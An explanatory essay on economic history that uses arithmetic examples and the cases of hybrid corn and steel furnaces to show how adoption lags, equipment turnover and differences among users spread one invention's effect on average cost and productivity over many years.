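# How adoption and equipment-replacement lags spread one invention's effect over years

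## How a single step in technology becomes a gradual change in the average

Technology diffusion is the spread of a new method or product among the people and firms that could use it. Economists treat it as a separate subject from invention, largely because the two happen on such different timescales. An invention becomes workable at an identifiable date. The economic historian Paul David (1990), for instance, dates the carbon-filament lamp of Edison and Swan to 1879 and Edison's central generating stations in New York and London to 1881. Electricity has no comparable date for making the average factory cheaper to run, because that change happened gradually. Hall and Khan (2003) write in *Adoption of New Technology* that invention often looks like a single jump, while diffusion usually looks continuous and rather slow, and that diffusion ultimately sets the pace of productivity growth.

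Even if technology advances in jumps, the average cost of a good or the average output per worker can change smoothly. Overlap among many inventions may explain some of this smoothness. But even a single invention affects the average gradually, and simple arithmetic shows how gradually.

Adoption is one user's decision to start using the invention. A diffusion curve plots the share of potential users that have adopted it, or the share of output made with it, against time. The two shares can differ a good deal. If adopting plants each make twice as much as the others, adoption by half the plants covers two thirds of output. Average cost depends on the share of output, so D(t) stands for that share in the formulas below.

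Best practice is the cost or productivity of the newest method in use. Average practice is the cost or productivity of all methods in use, weighted by output. The gap between them is the improvement still to come as the newest method spreads, and it can be expressed as the number of years average practice lags behind. *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* measures this lag for mainframe computers between 1968 and 1983, when the technology improved dramatically. It finds that average practice advanced as rapidly as best practice and was at most six to seven years behind it.

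Four kinds of lag delay the change in the average. The simplest is gradual adoption, in which users decide to adopt at different times. Hall and Khan point out that users usually choose between adopting now and adopting later, not between adopting and never adopting. Waiting is often reasonable because most of the costs come at the start and can't be recovered, while the benefits arrive over many years.

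Stock turnover is the replacement of equipment as it retires, together with the dilution of the existing stock by additions. It matters when the invention is an embodied improvement, which users can get only by buying new equipment. Equipment built in the same period to the same state of the art forms a vintage, and an industry normally runs several vintages side by side. Harcourt explains in *Pay Policy, Accumulation and Productivity* that an old machine with high running costs is still worth running as long as it covers them. Owners can apply a disembodied improvement to equipment they already have, without waiting for stock turnover.

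An invention's effect also depends on retooling and complementary investment. Retooling is the redesign of buildings, layout, machinery and work so that users can benefit from the invention. Complementary investment is the spending on training, processes, data and organisation without which the invention yields little. The two are hard to separate in practice, and Hall and Khan's list of adoption costs includes employee training, updates to connected machines and the output lost while a plant shuts for installation. The distinction is still useful because an unsuitable building may limit the gains from an invention as much as a lack of training does.

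### Average cost during the changeover

Suppose the old method makes a unit of output at cost c_old, and the invention cuts that cost by a fraction s. At time t a share D(t) of output comes from the new method and the rest from the old one. The average unit cost is then

c(t) = (1 − D(t)) · c_old + D(t) · (1 − s) · c_old = c_old[1 − sD(t)].

The size of the invention, s, determines how far the average will eventually fall, and D alone determines the timing. The path of average cost is the diffusion curve turned upside down and shrunk by the factor s. The formula assumes that the old method's cost stays constant and that every user gets the same saving, neither of which is likely to hold exactly.

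Take a saving of 20%, so that unit cost goes from 100 to 80. If every user switched on the same day, the average would drop by 20 points that day. Now let the users switch along a logistic curve, the usual choice for D:

D(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−b(t−m))).

Here m is the date at which half of output uses the invention, and b sets the steepness. The curve is easier to grasp through the odds, D/(1 − D), which grow at the constant rate b. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9 and at 90% they are 9 to 1. Between those points the odds have to grow 81-fold, which takes (ln 81)/b, or 4.39/b, years. Diffusion researchers commonly use this interval as their measure of how long an innovation takes to spread. If it lasts ten years, b is 0.439, and the changeover looks like this:

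| Years from the midpoint | Share of output using the invention | Average cost (old method = 100) | Rate of fall, points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.2% | 99.8 | 0.1 |
| −5 | 10% | 98.0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 90.0 | 2.2 |
| +5 | 90% | 82.0 | 0.8 |
| +10 | 98.8% | 80.2 | 0.1 |

The slope of the logistic curve is bD(1 − D), which is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals b/4. So about 11% of output changes over in the busiest year, and a 20% saving on 11% of output is 2.2%. A step of 20 points has become a slide that never exceeds about 2.2% of the original level a year. (Average cost has already come down to 90 by then, so as a fraction of its current level the fall is 2.4%.)

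Adoption takes ten years to rise from 10% to 90%, but the table covers twenty years because it includes the slow start and finish, which are easy to overlook. At the start, average cost falls by a tenth of a point a year, which few cost surveys would detect. An observer at that date could reasonably report that the invention works and that some users are enthusiastic about it, but that it has made no difference to the industry.

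This arithmetic does not depend on why adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Hall and Khan note that any distribution of adoption dates with a single peak will produce one, and quite different user behaviour can produce that peak. The economist Zvi Griliches, whose study of hybrid corn made the logistic curve standard in this field, later described time in his use of the curve as essentially exogenous, meaning that the curve showed when adoption happened but did not explain why.

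### When the saving waits for old machines to retire

Suppose the same 20% saving comes only with a new machine. Every machine lasts 20 years, the number of machines is constant, and their ages are spread evenly from 0 to 20 years. Everyone who buys a machine after the invention buys the new type, so none of the delay comes from users' hesitation. One machine in twenty retires each year, so the new type's share after t years is D(t) = t/20. Average cost falls by 1% of its original level each year for 20 years, then stops falling.

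The average follows a straight ramp that starts and stops abruptly. Its slope is less than half the steepest slope in the logistic example. Steady buying in the past produces this ramp by spreading the machines' ages evenly. Suppose the industry had instead bought all its machines in one boom, five years before the invention. Because the machines last 20 years, the average would stay the same for fifteen years and then fall by 20 points in a single step when they all retired.

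Machines don't all retire at a set age, though. The opposite simplification is constant proportional scrappage, in which a fixed fraction δ of the surviving old machines leaves each year whatever their age, so that

D(t) = 1 − e^(−δt).

With δ at 5% a year, the average machine again lasts 20 years, and average cost again starts falling by 1% of its original level a year. But this time the fall slows from the start, because fewer and fewer old machines are left to scrap. After 20 years, when the straight ramp has finished, new machines produce 63% of output and average cost is 87.4. New machines reach 90% of output after 46 years.

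Although the two stocks have the same average machine life, the difference is large because the machines in place at the date of the invention have different remaining lives. In the evenly aged stock they have ten years left on average. Under proportional scrappage they have twenty, because an old machine has the same expected remaining life as a new one. Real equipment presumably falls between these cases, and anyone who forecasts diffusion from an average service life is choosing between them, perhaps without realizing it.

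A new type of machine spreads faster when the total stock is growing. If the stock grows at a rate g and all the additions are of the new type, the old machines' share shrinks at a rate of δ + g. With 5% scrappage and 5% growth, the new type reaches 90% of the stock in 23 years, half the time it needs in a stock of constant size. The old machines' share falls faster because the total is growing, not because they are retired earlier.

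### One invention, one wave of growth

Average cost is a level, while most arguments about technology and the economy concern growth rates. David (2003) examines the link between the two in a memorial paper, *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, and complains that economists had never worked it out formally.

His simplest case has an old method with labour productivity π_old (output per unit of labour) and a new method with a higher productivity π_new, both constant. The labour needed for an average unit of output is

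(1 − D)/π_old + D/π_new.

Average labour productivity is the inverse of this. Write β = 1 − π_old/π_new for the fraction of labour that the new method saves on each unit, and the average becomes

π = π_old/(1 − βD).

Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives the growth rate:

growth of π = βD′/(1 − βD),

where D′ is the increase in D per year. The numerator is the cost formula over again, with β in place of s. The denominator is the new element. Each further percentage point of output that changes over saves the same absolute amount of labour, but it saves it from a shrinking total. When the invention doubles productivity, moving the first 1% of output saves 0.5% of the labour then in use. By the time 90% of output has moved, the industry needs only 55% of its original labour per unit, and moving another 1% saves 0.9% of that. So for a while the growth rate keeps rising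 even though adoption has passed its fastest point.

Let R be the ratio π_new/π_old. On a logistic curve, productivity grows fastest when D = √R/(1 + √R), at a rate of b(√R − 1)/(√R + 1). If an invention doubles productivity and spreads on the same ten-year curve as before, productivity growth peaks at about 7.5% a year, when D reaches 0.59.

For a doubling, growth peaks about nine and a half months after the midpoint. Growth is already 7.3% a year at the midpoint, so David's delay is slight in this case. The delay becomes substantial only for very large inventions. With a tenfold gain, the peak comes 2.6 years after the midpoint, at D = 0.76.

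The area under the wave, which is the invention's total contribution to the logarithm of productivity, is ln R however quickly users adopt. For a doubling, it is 0.69. If the changeover takes twenty years instead of ten, the peak falls from 7.5% to under 4%, but the wave lasts twice as long. Once the new technique has reached every use open to it, growth from this source returns to zero, and further growth has to come from further inventions. David compares diffusion to "a fire that consumes its own fuel". A revised version of the paper, David (2015), in *Zvi Griliches and the Economics of Technology Diffusion*, connects the wave in productivity with a surge in investment. Such a surge would be expected when the invention is built into equipment, because purchases of the new machines also rise and fall with D′.

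Productivity growth depends on the absolute change in D, but reports of a new technology's progress tend to give the proportional change, and David warns against confusing the two. On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate of D is b(1 − D), which is highest at the start and then declines. In the 20% example, doubling use from 1% to 2% of output lowers average cost by 0.2 points, while raising it from 45% to 56%, an increase of only about a quarter, lowers average cost by 2.2 points. We should therefore expect the fastest proportional growth in use to come well before noticeable growth in productivity.

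Labour productivity can also overstate the gain from an invention. David's old method uses only labour, while his new one also uses machines, which add to its cost. In his simulations, the new method starts out with 2.5 times the labour productivity of the old one, and labour receives half the value of what it produces. At an unchanged wage, the labour in each unit then costs 40% of the old unit cost. If that is half of the new unit cost, the new unit cost is 80% of the old. A 60% saving of labour therefore reduces cost by only 20%, the same as in the running example. For this reason, economists often prefer total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, and David carries his calculation through to it.

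### Learning by users

So far the new method's productivity, π_new, has been constant. David thinks this is unrealistic, and he cites many industry studies, from petroleum refining to cotton textiles, in which improvements made after the original innovation mattered a great deal. He therefore lets π_new rise with the extent of diffusion, D, in proportion to D^θ, where θ is between 0 and 1, so a given percentage increase in use raises productivity by a smaller percentage.

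Adoption now affects the average in two ways. Output moves from the old method to the better one, as before. In addition, everyone who already uses the new method gets a little better at it. The second effect is worth little when 5% of output uses the invention and a lot when 60% does, so learning adds most to growth in the later part of the changeover. Combining the two effects gives

growth of π = D′[β + θ(1 − β)]/(1 − βD),

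with β itself rising as the new method improves.

Suppose the new method is twice as productive as the old by the time 10% of output uses it, and θ is 0.2, the middle of the three values David simulates (0, 0.2 and 0.4). The new method ends up 3.2 times as productive as the old. On the same ten-year logistic curve, learning raises peak growth from 7.5% to about 12.6% a year and delays the peak to D = 0.66, about eighteen months after the midpoint.

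David admits that the calculation improves the new method while leaving the adoption curve unchanged. Ordinarily, a better method would lead hesitant users to adopt sooner, which would steepen the curve. To keep the curve unchanged, David has to assume that the remaining users' circumstances shift in just the right way to offset this effect. The direction of David's result seems safe enough, but the exact figures, including the ones just given, are less reliable.

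### Pure delay and spread-out lag

Every curve above started from the same step in technology on one date. The average changed gradually because lags differed between users, and the average length of those lags had little to do with it.

At a given date, D is the share of output whose users had a lag shorter than the time since the invention. If every user has a lag of exactly three years (a pure delay), D stays at 0 for three years and then jumps to 1, so average cost in the running example falls from 100 to 80 in a day, three years after the invention. Average cost falls gradually only if the length of the lag varies across users (a spread-out lag).

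In *The Diffusion of Innovations*, Trajtenberg and Yitzhaki argue that forcing diffusion data into a logistic curve can badly bias estimates of speed. They propose measuring the spread with Gini's expected mean difference, which here is the average number of years between the adoption dates of two users picked at random. It is 4.6 years for the ten-year logistic curve, 6.7 years for the evenly aged machines, and 20 years for proportional scrappage at 5%. For a pure delay of any length, it is zero.

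David argues that if firms were identical, they would all choose the same adoption date, and any gradual change would reflect only the queue for new machines. In his theory, a firm should wait as long as the interest it saves by not buying, plus the amount by which the machine's price is falling, exceeds the yearly gain from having the machine.

Suppose a machine costs $1 million, its price falls by 10% a year, and the interest rate is 5%. Waiting the first year saves about $150,000. A firm that would gain $100,000 a year from the machine should therefore wait, even though buying now would be profitable, since a permanent gain of that size is worth $2 million today. It should buy after four years, when the price has dropped to about $667,000. If every firm would gain $100,000 a year, they all buy then, so the industry doesn't change for four years and then changes in a single step.

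When firms would gain different amounts from the new technology, they adopt it at different times, and the step spreads out over years. A firm that would gain only $50,000 a year waits about eleven years. With the price falling by 10% a year, a ten-year gap between two firms' adoption dates requires one to gain 2.7 times as much as the other, which is not an extreme difference between firms in one industry. The same price decline could produce the ten-year curve of the running example if users at the 90th percentile of gains would gain 2.7 times as much as users at the 10th.

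David's simulations separate these two influences. In each one, the adoption threshold, the point at which the invention becomes worth having, falls at the same rapid rate, and he varies only how much the users differ. The rise from 10% to 90% takes roughly 24 years in the most uniform population, 33 in the intermediate one and 49 in the most varied. As the users become more varied, productivity growth also peaks later and at a lower rate. On his account, explanations that consider only the falling price of the new equipment, as if there were one typical buyer, are incomplete because they leave out the differences among users.

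Trivedi (1985) gives a more general treatment in *Distributed Lags, Aggregation and Compounding*. He shows how the standard forms of distributed lag, an effect spread over many periods, result from adding up units that differ. He then splits the economy-wide lag into the response of the individual unit and the variation in that response. The individual response can itself be gradual, as when a company converts one of its ten plants each year. The rule about differences still holds if one counts each plant, rather than the company, as the user.

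Whether a lag counts as a pure delay therefore depends on which average is measured. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) builds on a finding by Comin and Hobijn that countries' diffusion curves, for telephone lines among other things, have roughly the same shape, shifted up or down and earlier or later. The shift in time represents how long the technology took to arrive. Within one country, this is a pure delay because it postpones the whole curve without flattening it. For the world average, the lag is spread out because arrival dates differ between countries. If two countries of equal output both follow the ten-year curve, one 20 years after the other, their joint rise from 10% to 90% takes about 26 years, and their joint average cost falls in two separate waves of at most 1.1 points a year each. David makes a similar point about hybrid corn, for which a curve for the whole United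 States would be far more drawn out than the curve for any one state.

When best practice improves steadily instead of in a step, the data may not show whether users' lags are all alike or scattered over decades. If the newest method gets better by the same amount every year, average practice improves by that amount too and trails by the average lag in either case. Ordinary mainframes trailed the best ones by six or seven years, but it is impossible to tell from that gap alone which kind of lag was at work. To find out, one has to observe how average practice changes after a jump in best practice.

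When lags occur in sequence, the smoothing they add is not proportional to their length. Suppose that users decide to adopt along the ten-year logistic curve, and each then waits for its present machine to reach the end of its 20-year life. The average waiting times add up in full, but the steepest fall in average cost is 0.98% of the original level a year, against 1% if everyone had decided at once. The spread in decision dates makes the decline begin and end more gradually but barely changes its slope, because the spread in machine ages was already wider. If every user also needs three years of retooling, the whole decline starts three years later with exactly the same slope.

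## Hybrid corn: slow adoption without durable equipment

When machines last 20 years, differences in when their owners decide to switch barely show in the average. Corn seed lasts only one season, so no old stock has to wear out before farmers can switch to a better seed. If every American farmer had wanted hybrid corn seed in the same spring, and seed companies had had enough to sell, it could have gone from none of the crop to all of it within a year. According to Sutch's *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests* (2008), hybrids covered 0.1% of the nation's corn acreage in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960. Stock turnover can't explain those 27 years, so the lags must have come mostly from decisions by farmers or seed companies.

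Growing hybrid corn could still require some durable equipment. David points out that hybrid plants drew more nutrients from the soil, so a farmer who wanted the full benefit might have to buy fertilizer tanks, dig wells, fight more weeds and hold enough cash to buy seed again after a failed harvest. But a farmer could start with a few acres and a planter he already owned, whereas a steelmaker adopting a new furnace can rarely start so small.

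### What hybrid seed was

Before hybrids, American farmers grew open-pollinated corn. The wind carried pollen between plants, and farmers saved seed from the best ears for the next year. To make a hybrid, a breeder pollinates corn plants with their own pollen for four or more years, keeping the best of each generation. The resulting inbred lines are weak, but crossing two unrelated lines restores vigor, and some crosses outyield the original corn.

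The plant breeders George Shull and Edward East had worked this out by 1908, but the seed had to grow on one of the weak inbred parents, so it was scarce, expensive and often the wrong size for planting machines. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station, proposed crossing two hybrids. This "double cross" made hybrid corn practical because the commercial seed grew on a vigorous plant. Farmers who planted it had to buy fresh seed every year instead of saving their own.

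The usual estimate is that hybrid seed raised corn yields per acre by 15 to 20%. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, cites estimates for Kansas in which the extra spending on seed returned 300 to 1,000%, so the slow adoption needs an explanation.

### Three numbers for each state

Griliches used the yearly percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 states that grew almost all the country's corn, and in 132 smaller districts within them. He fitted a logistic curve to each, adding to the earlier formula a ceiling K, which may be below 100%. He chose K by plotting the data on special graph paper and adjusting K until the points fell on a straight line. This gave him a starting date (when hybrids reached 10% of the ceiling), a speed (the steepness b) and a ceiling for each area. He regarded the logistic as a way to summarize the data, "perhaps somewhat more sophisticated than a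 simple average".

His estimates for four states show how much the numbers vary. The last row combines the four curves as if each state grew the same amount of corn.

| | Reached 10% of ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1935.7 | 4.3 | 100% |
| Kansas | 1940.4 | 9.8 | 94% |
| Texas | 1943.6 | 8.0 | 78% |
| Georgia | 1947.9 | 8.8 | 80% |
| Four states combined | 1937.1 | 16.3 | 88% |

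The combined curve takes far longer than any of its parts. It is also slower than Tennessee, the slowest of the 31 states, which took about 13 years. In Iowa's busiest year a quarter of the corn land changed over, while the combined figure never rises by as much as 7 points in a year. Most of the extra length comes from the staggered starts, because Iowa had practically finished before Georgia began. (Iowa really grew much more corn than Georgia, so the true national curve has a different shape, but the stretching is the same.)

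The same thing happens inside a state. Illinois as a whole took 5.6 years, while seven of the nine districts that Griliches fitted there took between 3.7 and 4.8 years. Two districts in the south started later and stretched the state's curve. Griliches noticed this and found no way to correct for it. David asks why one should stop at the district, since counties and individual farms differ too.

### The seed companies' lag and the farmers' lag

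Griliches warns against reading the Georgia figures as evidence that southern farmers were cautious. A hybrid bred for Iowa's growing season doesn't necessarily do well in Georgia, so breeders had to develop suitable seed for each region separately. For this reason, he calls hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Good hybrids for the South didn't appear until the mid-1940s.

He therefore attributes the starting date mainly to the suppliers. Seed companies first entered the areas where they expected the most profit, which were those densely planted with corn. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports a rank correlation of 0.7 between the density of corn in an area and how early companies entered it, rising to 0.9 without the Southeast. This would explain why Jones's invention, made in Connecticut, first became a business in the Corn Belt. Selling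 was also cheaper there. Salesmen called on each Corn Belt farmer, while in the South, where each farm grew little corn, companies sold through stores. In some areas, public experiment stations did not share their inbred lines, or states used police powers to exclude outside seed companies.

Georgia reached 90% of its ceiling almost 17 years after Iowa. It had started about 12 years later, and slower acceptance by farmers added the rest. On these figures, roughly three quarters of the gap arose before most Georgia farmers had a hybrid worth planting. The split is approximate because the 10% date, used here as the start, already reflects some farmers' decisions. Griliches also tried an alternative starting point, the first year in which hybrids clearly beat the old varieties in official yield tests, which came on average about two years before the 10% date.

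Once good seed was on sale, farmers adopted it faster where they stood to gain more. If hybrids add the same percentage everywhere, they add more bushels where yields are already high. Across the 132 districts, Griliches found that adoption was about 1.5 times as fast where the pre-hybrid yield was twice as high, and about 1.4 times as fast where farms had twice the corn acreage. These two variables accounted for 69% of the variation in speed. He reasoned partly that farmers notice a large difference sooner than a small one. The same two variables explained much of the variation in ceilings. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid use levelled off at 30 to 60% because the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land.

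This annoyed rural sociologists, especially his remark that "sociological" influences tended to cancel out over the long run. He had tried an index of farmers' living standards and found that it added nothing. But he conceded that poor people and poor corn land went together so closely in the United States that he could hardly distinguish their effects in his data.

### What Iowa farmers did

Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change* recounts that in a study funded by the Iowa Agricultural Experiment Station in 1942, the sociologist Bryce Ryan sent his assistant, Neal Gross, to interview some 300 farmers around the towns of Scranton and Grand Junction. Ryan and Gross published their best-known article on the results in 1943. Their longer account, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, reports that the seed left the experimental stage around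 1927 and was in nearly universal use among Iowa farmers a little over ten years later. Some farmers nevertheless used it ten years or more before others. Farmers usually first heard about the seed from salesmen, but neighbors did most of the persuading.

*How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a 1955 report from Iowa's extension service, gives an average of seven years between farmers in the state hearing about hybrid corn and adopting it. Griliches uses Ryan's data to show that almost no farmers planted all their corn land with hybrids the first time. Most tried them on a small part of it, and only late adopters, who had watched other farmers use hybrids, started with more. The share of farmers who had tried hybrids was therefore much higher than the share of corn acreage planted with them.

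The seven-year average wait is consistent with the 4.3 years that Iowa's acreage took to go from 10% to 90%, because the two figures measure different things. If most farmers heard of the seed at about the same time and then waited about the same number of years, the wait mostly delayed Iowa's curve and hardly flattened it.

### Two explanations for the same curve

The economist Edwin Mansfield supplied a reason for the logistic shape in 1961, borrowing the mathematics of epidemics. In his contagion model, people adopt an invention after learning about it from someone who already uses it. Suppose a share D of farmers uses hybrids and farmers meet at random. The chance that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to D(1 − D). If a constant fraction of these meetings wins a convert, then

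dD/dt = bD(1 − D),

where b combines how often farmers meet and how convincing the users are. This is the slope of the logistic curve, so adoption follows that curve. With Iowa's b of 1.02, each user wins over about one other farmer a year at the start, when almost everyone is still a non-user. Later, most of the people a user meets have already switched, so the spread slows down.

David's threshold model produces the same curve without assuming that any farmer is ignorant of the invention. It grew out of his study of the mechanical reaper in the Midwest before the Civil War. A reaper cost the same whether it cut 20 acres of wheat or 200, so it paid only on farms above a certain size, and a small farmer who knew all about reapers could be right not to buy one. Farmers with a lot of grain bought first. Those with smaller farms followed as harvest wages rose relative to the cost of the machine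 and as Cyrus McCormick improved his design.

To turn this into a curve, let z* be the break-even size. Suppose the share of output from farms larger than any size z is

1/(1 + (z/z_mid)^γ),

where half of output comes from farms larger than z_mid, and a higher γ means that farms are more alike. Now let the break-even size fall at a constant proportional rate λ, reaching z_mid at date m, so that z* = z_mid · e^(−λ(t−m)). Everyone above z* adopts. Substituting z* for z gives

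D(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−γλ(t−m))).

This is the logistic again, with b = γλ. If the break-even size fell by 22% a year (λ = 0.25), γ would have to be about 4.1 to match Iowa's curve. The farm at the 90th percentile would then be 2.9 times as large as the one at the 10th, weighting farms by output.

So a good logistic fit is not evidence for either model. David adds a third process that produces the same curve, in which adopters have lower costs, earn more, reinvest their profits and gradually outgrow everyone else. The meaning of b also depends on the model. In Mansfield's, b rises with profitability because more people are persuaded to adopt a more profitable invention. In David's, b depends on how similar the farms are and how fast the threshold falls, so by itself it doesn't show how profitable the invention is. Iowa's curve might be steep partly because its farms were similar.

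Evidence about who adopted and when could separate the two models. If thresholds matter, large farms should adopt before small ones even when all are equally well informed, whereas under contagion, farmers with many adopting neighbors should go first, whatever the size of their farms. A sudden change in prices would also be a good test, because it should push a group of farms over the threshold at once but have little effect in a contagion model, where growth depends on the number of existing users.

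There is some evidence of this sort for hybrid corn, and it favors learning.

Griliches tried to explain year-to-year changes in hybrid use in Kansas by changes in corn prices, seed prices and the yield advantage, but the strong upward trend left nothing for these factors to explain. He thought the returns were too large for ordinary price movements to matter. If so, most of these farmers were already far above any cost threshold, and cost was not what held them back. The small first plantings also suggest that cost was not the obstacle. A fully informed farmer facing a fixed cost would spread it over as many acres as possible, whereas a farmer who wasn't sure the seed worked would try it on a few.

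### Drought and the first adopters

Sutch disputes the premise that hybrids were clearly worth buying from the start. He traces the 15 to 20% figure back to its sources and finds that none of them covers the early 1930s. His best data come from the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, in which farmers grew hybrid and open-pollinated corn in adjacent fields. In all but two of 166 comparisons between 1926 and 1940, the hybrids' average yield was at least 1% higher. But hybrid seed cost more, so a higher yield didn't guarantee a higher profit, and Sutch argues that the economic advantage was still ambiguous in 1936.

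Sutch argues in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn-Belt Drought on American Farmers’ Adoption* that the earliest buyers responded to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture. The department's head, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company, Pioneer Hi-Bred, and still had a financial interest in it. Some hybrids then did visibly better than ordinary corn in the droughts of 1934 and 1936. By Sutch's account, the resulting sales in 1937 and 1938 paid for research into hybrids that were also better in normal years, which kept adoption going.

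The timing of adoption in Iowa fits the drought explanation. Iowa farmers had passed 10% adoption by the spring planting of 1936, before that summer's drought, and most of the switching came in the four years after it. Farmers across a district also learn the same lesson from a drought in the same summer, which would bring their adoption dates closer together and might help explain why Iowa's curve is so steep.

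Meyers and Rhode (2020), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, find that hybrids in Iowa tolerated heat better than open-pollinated corn between 1928 and 1942, but they find no such advantage in other states. They also find little statistical evidence for the common claim that drought tolerance was a major reason for adoption. Farmers in Illinois or Indiana may still have been impressed by what they heard from Iowa, rather than by how the seed performed on their own land.

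### What happened to corn yields

American corn yields showed no trend from 1866 to 1936, averaging about 25 bushels an acre. Then they began to climb, and by 2000–2002 they averaged 135. Sutch notes that plant scientists often publish a graph of these yields to illustrate the hybrid revolution.

Hybrid corn's initial yield advantage explains only a small part of the rise in national yields. A 20% advantage on 25 bushels is 5 bushels, which adds less than 0.2 bushels a year to the national average when spread over the 27 years from 1933 to 1960. Iowa allows a closer comparison because it switched completely between 1933 and 1943. Its yields rose by 38% between those two years, and a 15 to 20% advantage would account for about half of that at most. This comparison is unreliable, however, because it uses only two harvests and weather affects both.

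Later hybrids contributed much more than the first ones. In field trials in central Iowa in 1989 and 1990, researchers grew 41 Pioneer varieties introduced between 1934 and 1989 alongside an old open-pollinated one. Yields rose by 1.16 bushels an acre for each year of later introduction, or about 64 bushels over the whole period. Breeding can't take all the credit, because the newer hybrids' advantage came from using more nitrogen and standing closer together, which required synthetic fertilizer and the replacement of horses by tractors. Sutch concludes that the increase can't really be divided among seed, fertilizer and machinery. He also finds similar upturns around the same time in cotton, wheat, tobacco, oats, potatoes and barley, and thinks cheap synthetic ammonia better explains why so many crops improved at once.

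## Steel furnaces and cars: waiting for old equipment to be replaced

A steelmaker who changes furnaces often has to shut one that still works, unlike a corn farmer changing seed. In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter explained that an installed machine is worth keeping while its running cost is below the full cost of a new one, including the cost of the capital.

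It is fair to compare the old machine's running cost with the new machine's full cost because the owner has already paid for the old one and can recover only its scrap value, but has not yet spent the money for the new one.

### A furnace worth keeping

Suppose a new furnace costs $100 to build per ton of annual steel capacity and lasts 20 years, and the interest rate is 8%. The owner needs $10.19 a year per ton of capacity to recover the cost with interest. The old furnace uses more labour and fuel but cheaper materials.

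| Cost per ton of steel | Old furnace | New furnace |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | $27 | $20 |
| Fuel | $5 | $0 |
| Materials and other | $25 | $30 |
| Running cost | $57 | $50 |
| Yearly capital charge | already spent | $10.19 |
| Cost to compare | $57 | $60.19 |

The old furnace costs 14% more to run, but the company should still keep it. If the company needs extra capacity, it should build the new type. Another furnace of the old type, at the same building cost, would make steel for $67.19 a ton. So the company can sensibly build new furnaces and keep old ones in the same year.

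Competition leads to the same result. If anyone can build a new furnace, the price of steel should settle near $60.19 a ton, which just covers the full cost of making steel in a new furnace. The old furnace then earns $3.19 a ton above its running cost, and its owner closes it when that margin disappears.

Rising wages shrink the margin because the old furnace uses more labour. If wages rise by 3% a year and other prices stay the same, the labour saving grows from $7 to $10.19 in just under 13 years, and replacing the old furnace becomes worthwhile. If wages rise by 5% a year, this takes under eight years. A 64% rise in the price of fuel would make the old furnace unprofitable immediately.

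The interest rate also strongly affects how long the old furnace stays in use. At 4%, the capital charge on the new furnace is $7.36 a ton, and with wages rising by 3% the old furnace is replaced in less than two years. At 12%, the charge is $13.39 a ton and the old furnace stays for about 22 years.

The need for repairs can also lead an owner to replace a furnace. Suppose the old furnace needs a rebuild that costs $20 per ton of yearly capacity and lasts five years. At 8% interest, this adds about $5 a ton to its running cost, enough to justify replacing it. Once the owner has paid for the rebuild, though, that money can't be recovered either, and the furnace is worth keeping again.

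Demand affects retirement through the price of steel. In a boom, companies can't build furnaces fast enough, so the price rises and even very inefficient furnaces make money. If a slump pushes the price down to $55, the old furnace closes and nobody replaces it. Steady growth in demand may not change the retirement date, but it reduces the old furnaces' share of output.

In its simple form, Salter's rule also ignores the improvements an owner expects in future furnaces. Anyone who buys a furnace this year is committed to this year's design for 20 years, so an owner who expects a much better design soon has a reason to wait past the date the rule gives.

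### How far average practice trails

Around the same time, economists developed growth models in which equipment never improves after it is installed, known as vintage-capital models. In Robert Solow's 1960 version, each year's machines are better than the previous year's, and companies keep using old machines but assign fewer workers to them as wages rise. In Leif Johansen's 1959 version, a company chooses how many workers a machine will need when it buys the machine and can't change the number later, so rising wages eventually drive old machines out of use, as in Salter's account.

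A simplified case shows what this does to average practice. Suppose labour is the only running cost, and that it takes up a fraction a of the price in the newest plants. Best-practice labour productivity and wages both grow at a rate g. A plant built T years ago needs e^(gT) times as much labour per ton as the newest one, so its labour cost is a·e^(gT) of the price. It closes when this reaches 1, at an age of

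T = ln(1/a)/g.

If a is 60% and g is 3% a year, plants close at 17 years. If progress is twice as fast and a stays the same, they close at eight and a half. In both cases, the oldest plant in use needs 1.67 times as much labour per ton as the newest. Faster progress shortens the lag in years between average and best practice, but it needn't reduce the percentage gap. In practice, a would have to fall if progress were faster, because a plant with a shorter life must recover its cost sooner, so the life of a plant would fall by less than half.

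Salter's figures for American blast furnaces show how far the average plant could lag behind the best. In 1911 the best plants made about 0.31 tons of pig iron per man-hour, and the average was 0.14. By 1926 the best had reached 0.57 and the average 0.30. The average had more than doubled but was still slightly below the best of 15 years earlier.

### The basic oxygen furnace

In the early 1950s most steel came from open-hearth furnaces, which burn fuel over a shallow bath of iron and scrap for several hours. The basic oxygen furnace blows pure oxygen onto molten iron. The oxygen burns off carbon, which releases enough heat to make the steel in under an hour without other fuel. But the furnace can't melt as much scrap as an open hearth, so cheap scrap reduces or even reverses its advantage. The first commercial plant opened in Linz, Austria, in 1952.

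How much a steelmaker gained from the new furnace depended on whether it already had an old one. Tarr (1980), in *On the Explanation of the Efficient Diffusion of Technology Across Nations*, cites three studies of planned plants in Latin America that estimated the new furnace's total cost per ton at 3 to 20% below the open hearth's. Two United Nations studies, in 1959 and 1962, concluded that nobody should build another open hearth.

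The case for replacing an existing furnace was much weaker. Tarr quotes estimates by Vaughan and Russell that the oxygen furnace saved at most $1.10 a ton in variable costs, in 1968 dollars, and cost over $7 a ton more to run than the open hearth when scrap was cheap. Since building it cost $18 per ton of annual capacity, they concluded that replacing a new, efficient open hearth made sense only at an interest rate of about 2% or less. Assuming the furnace lasts 20 years, saving $1.10 a year has a present value of $18 at 2% interest, but only $10.80 at 8%.

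Production statistics for the two countries give the following shares of crude steel made in basic oxygen furnaces:

| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3% | 12% |
| 1965 | 17% | 55% |
| 1970 | 48% | 79% |
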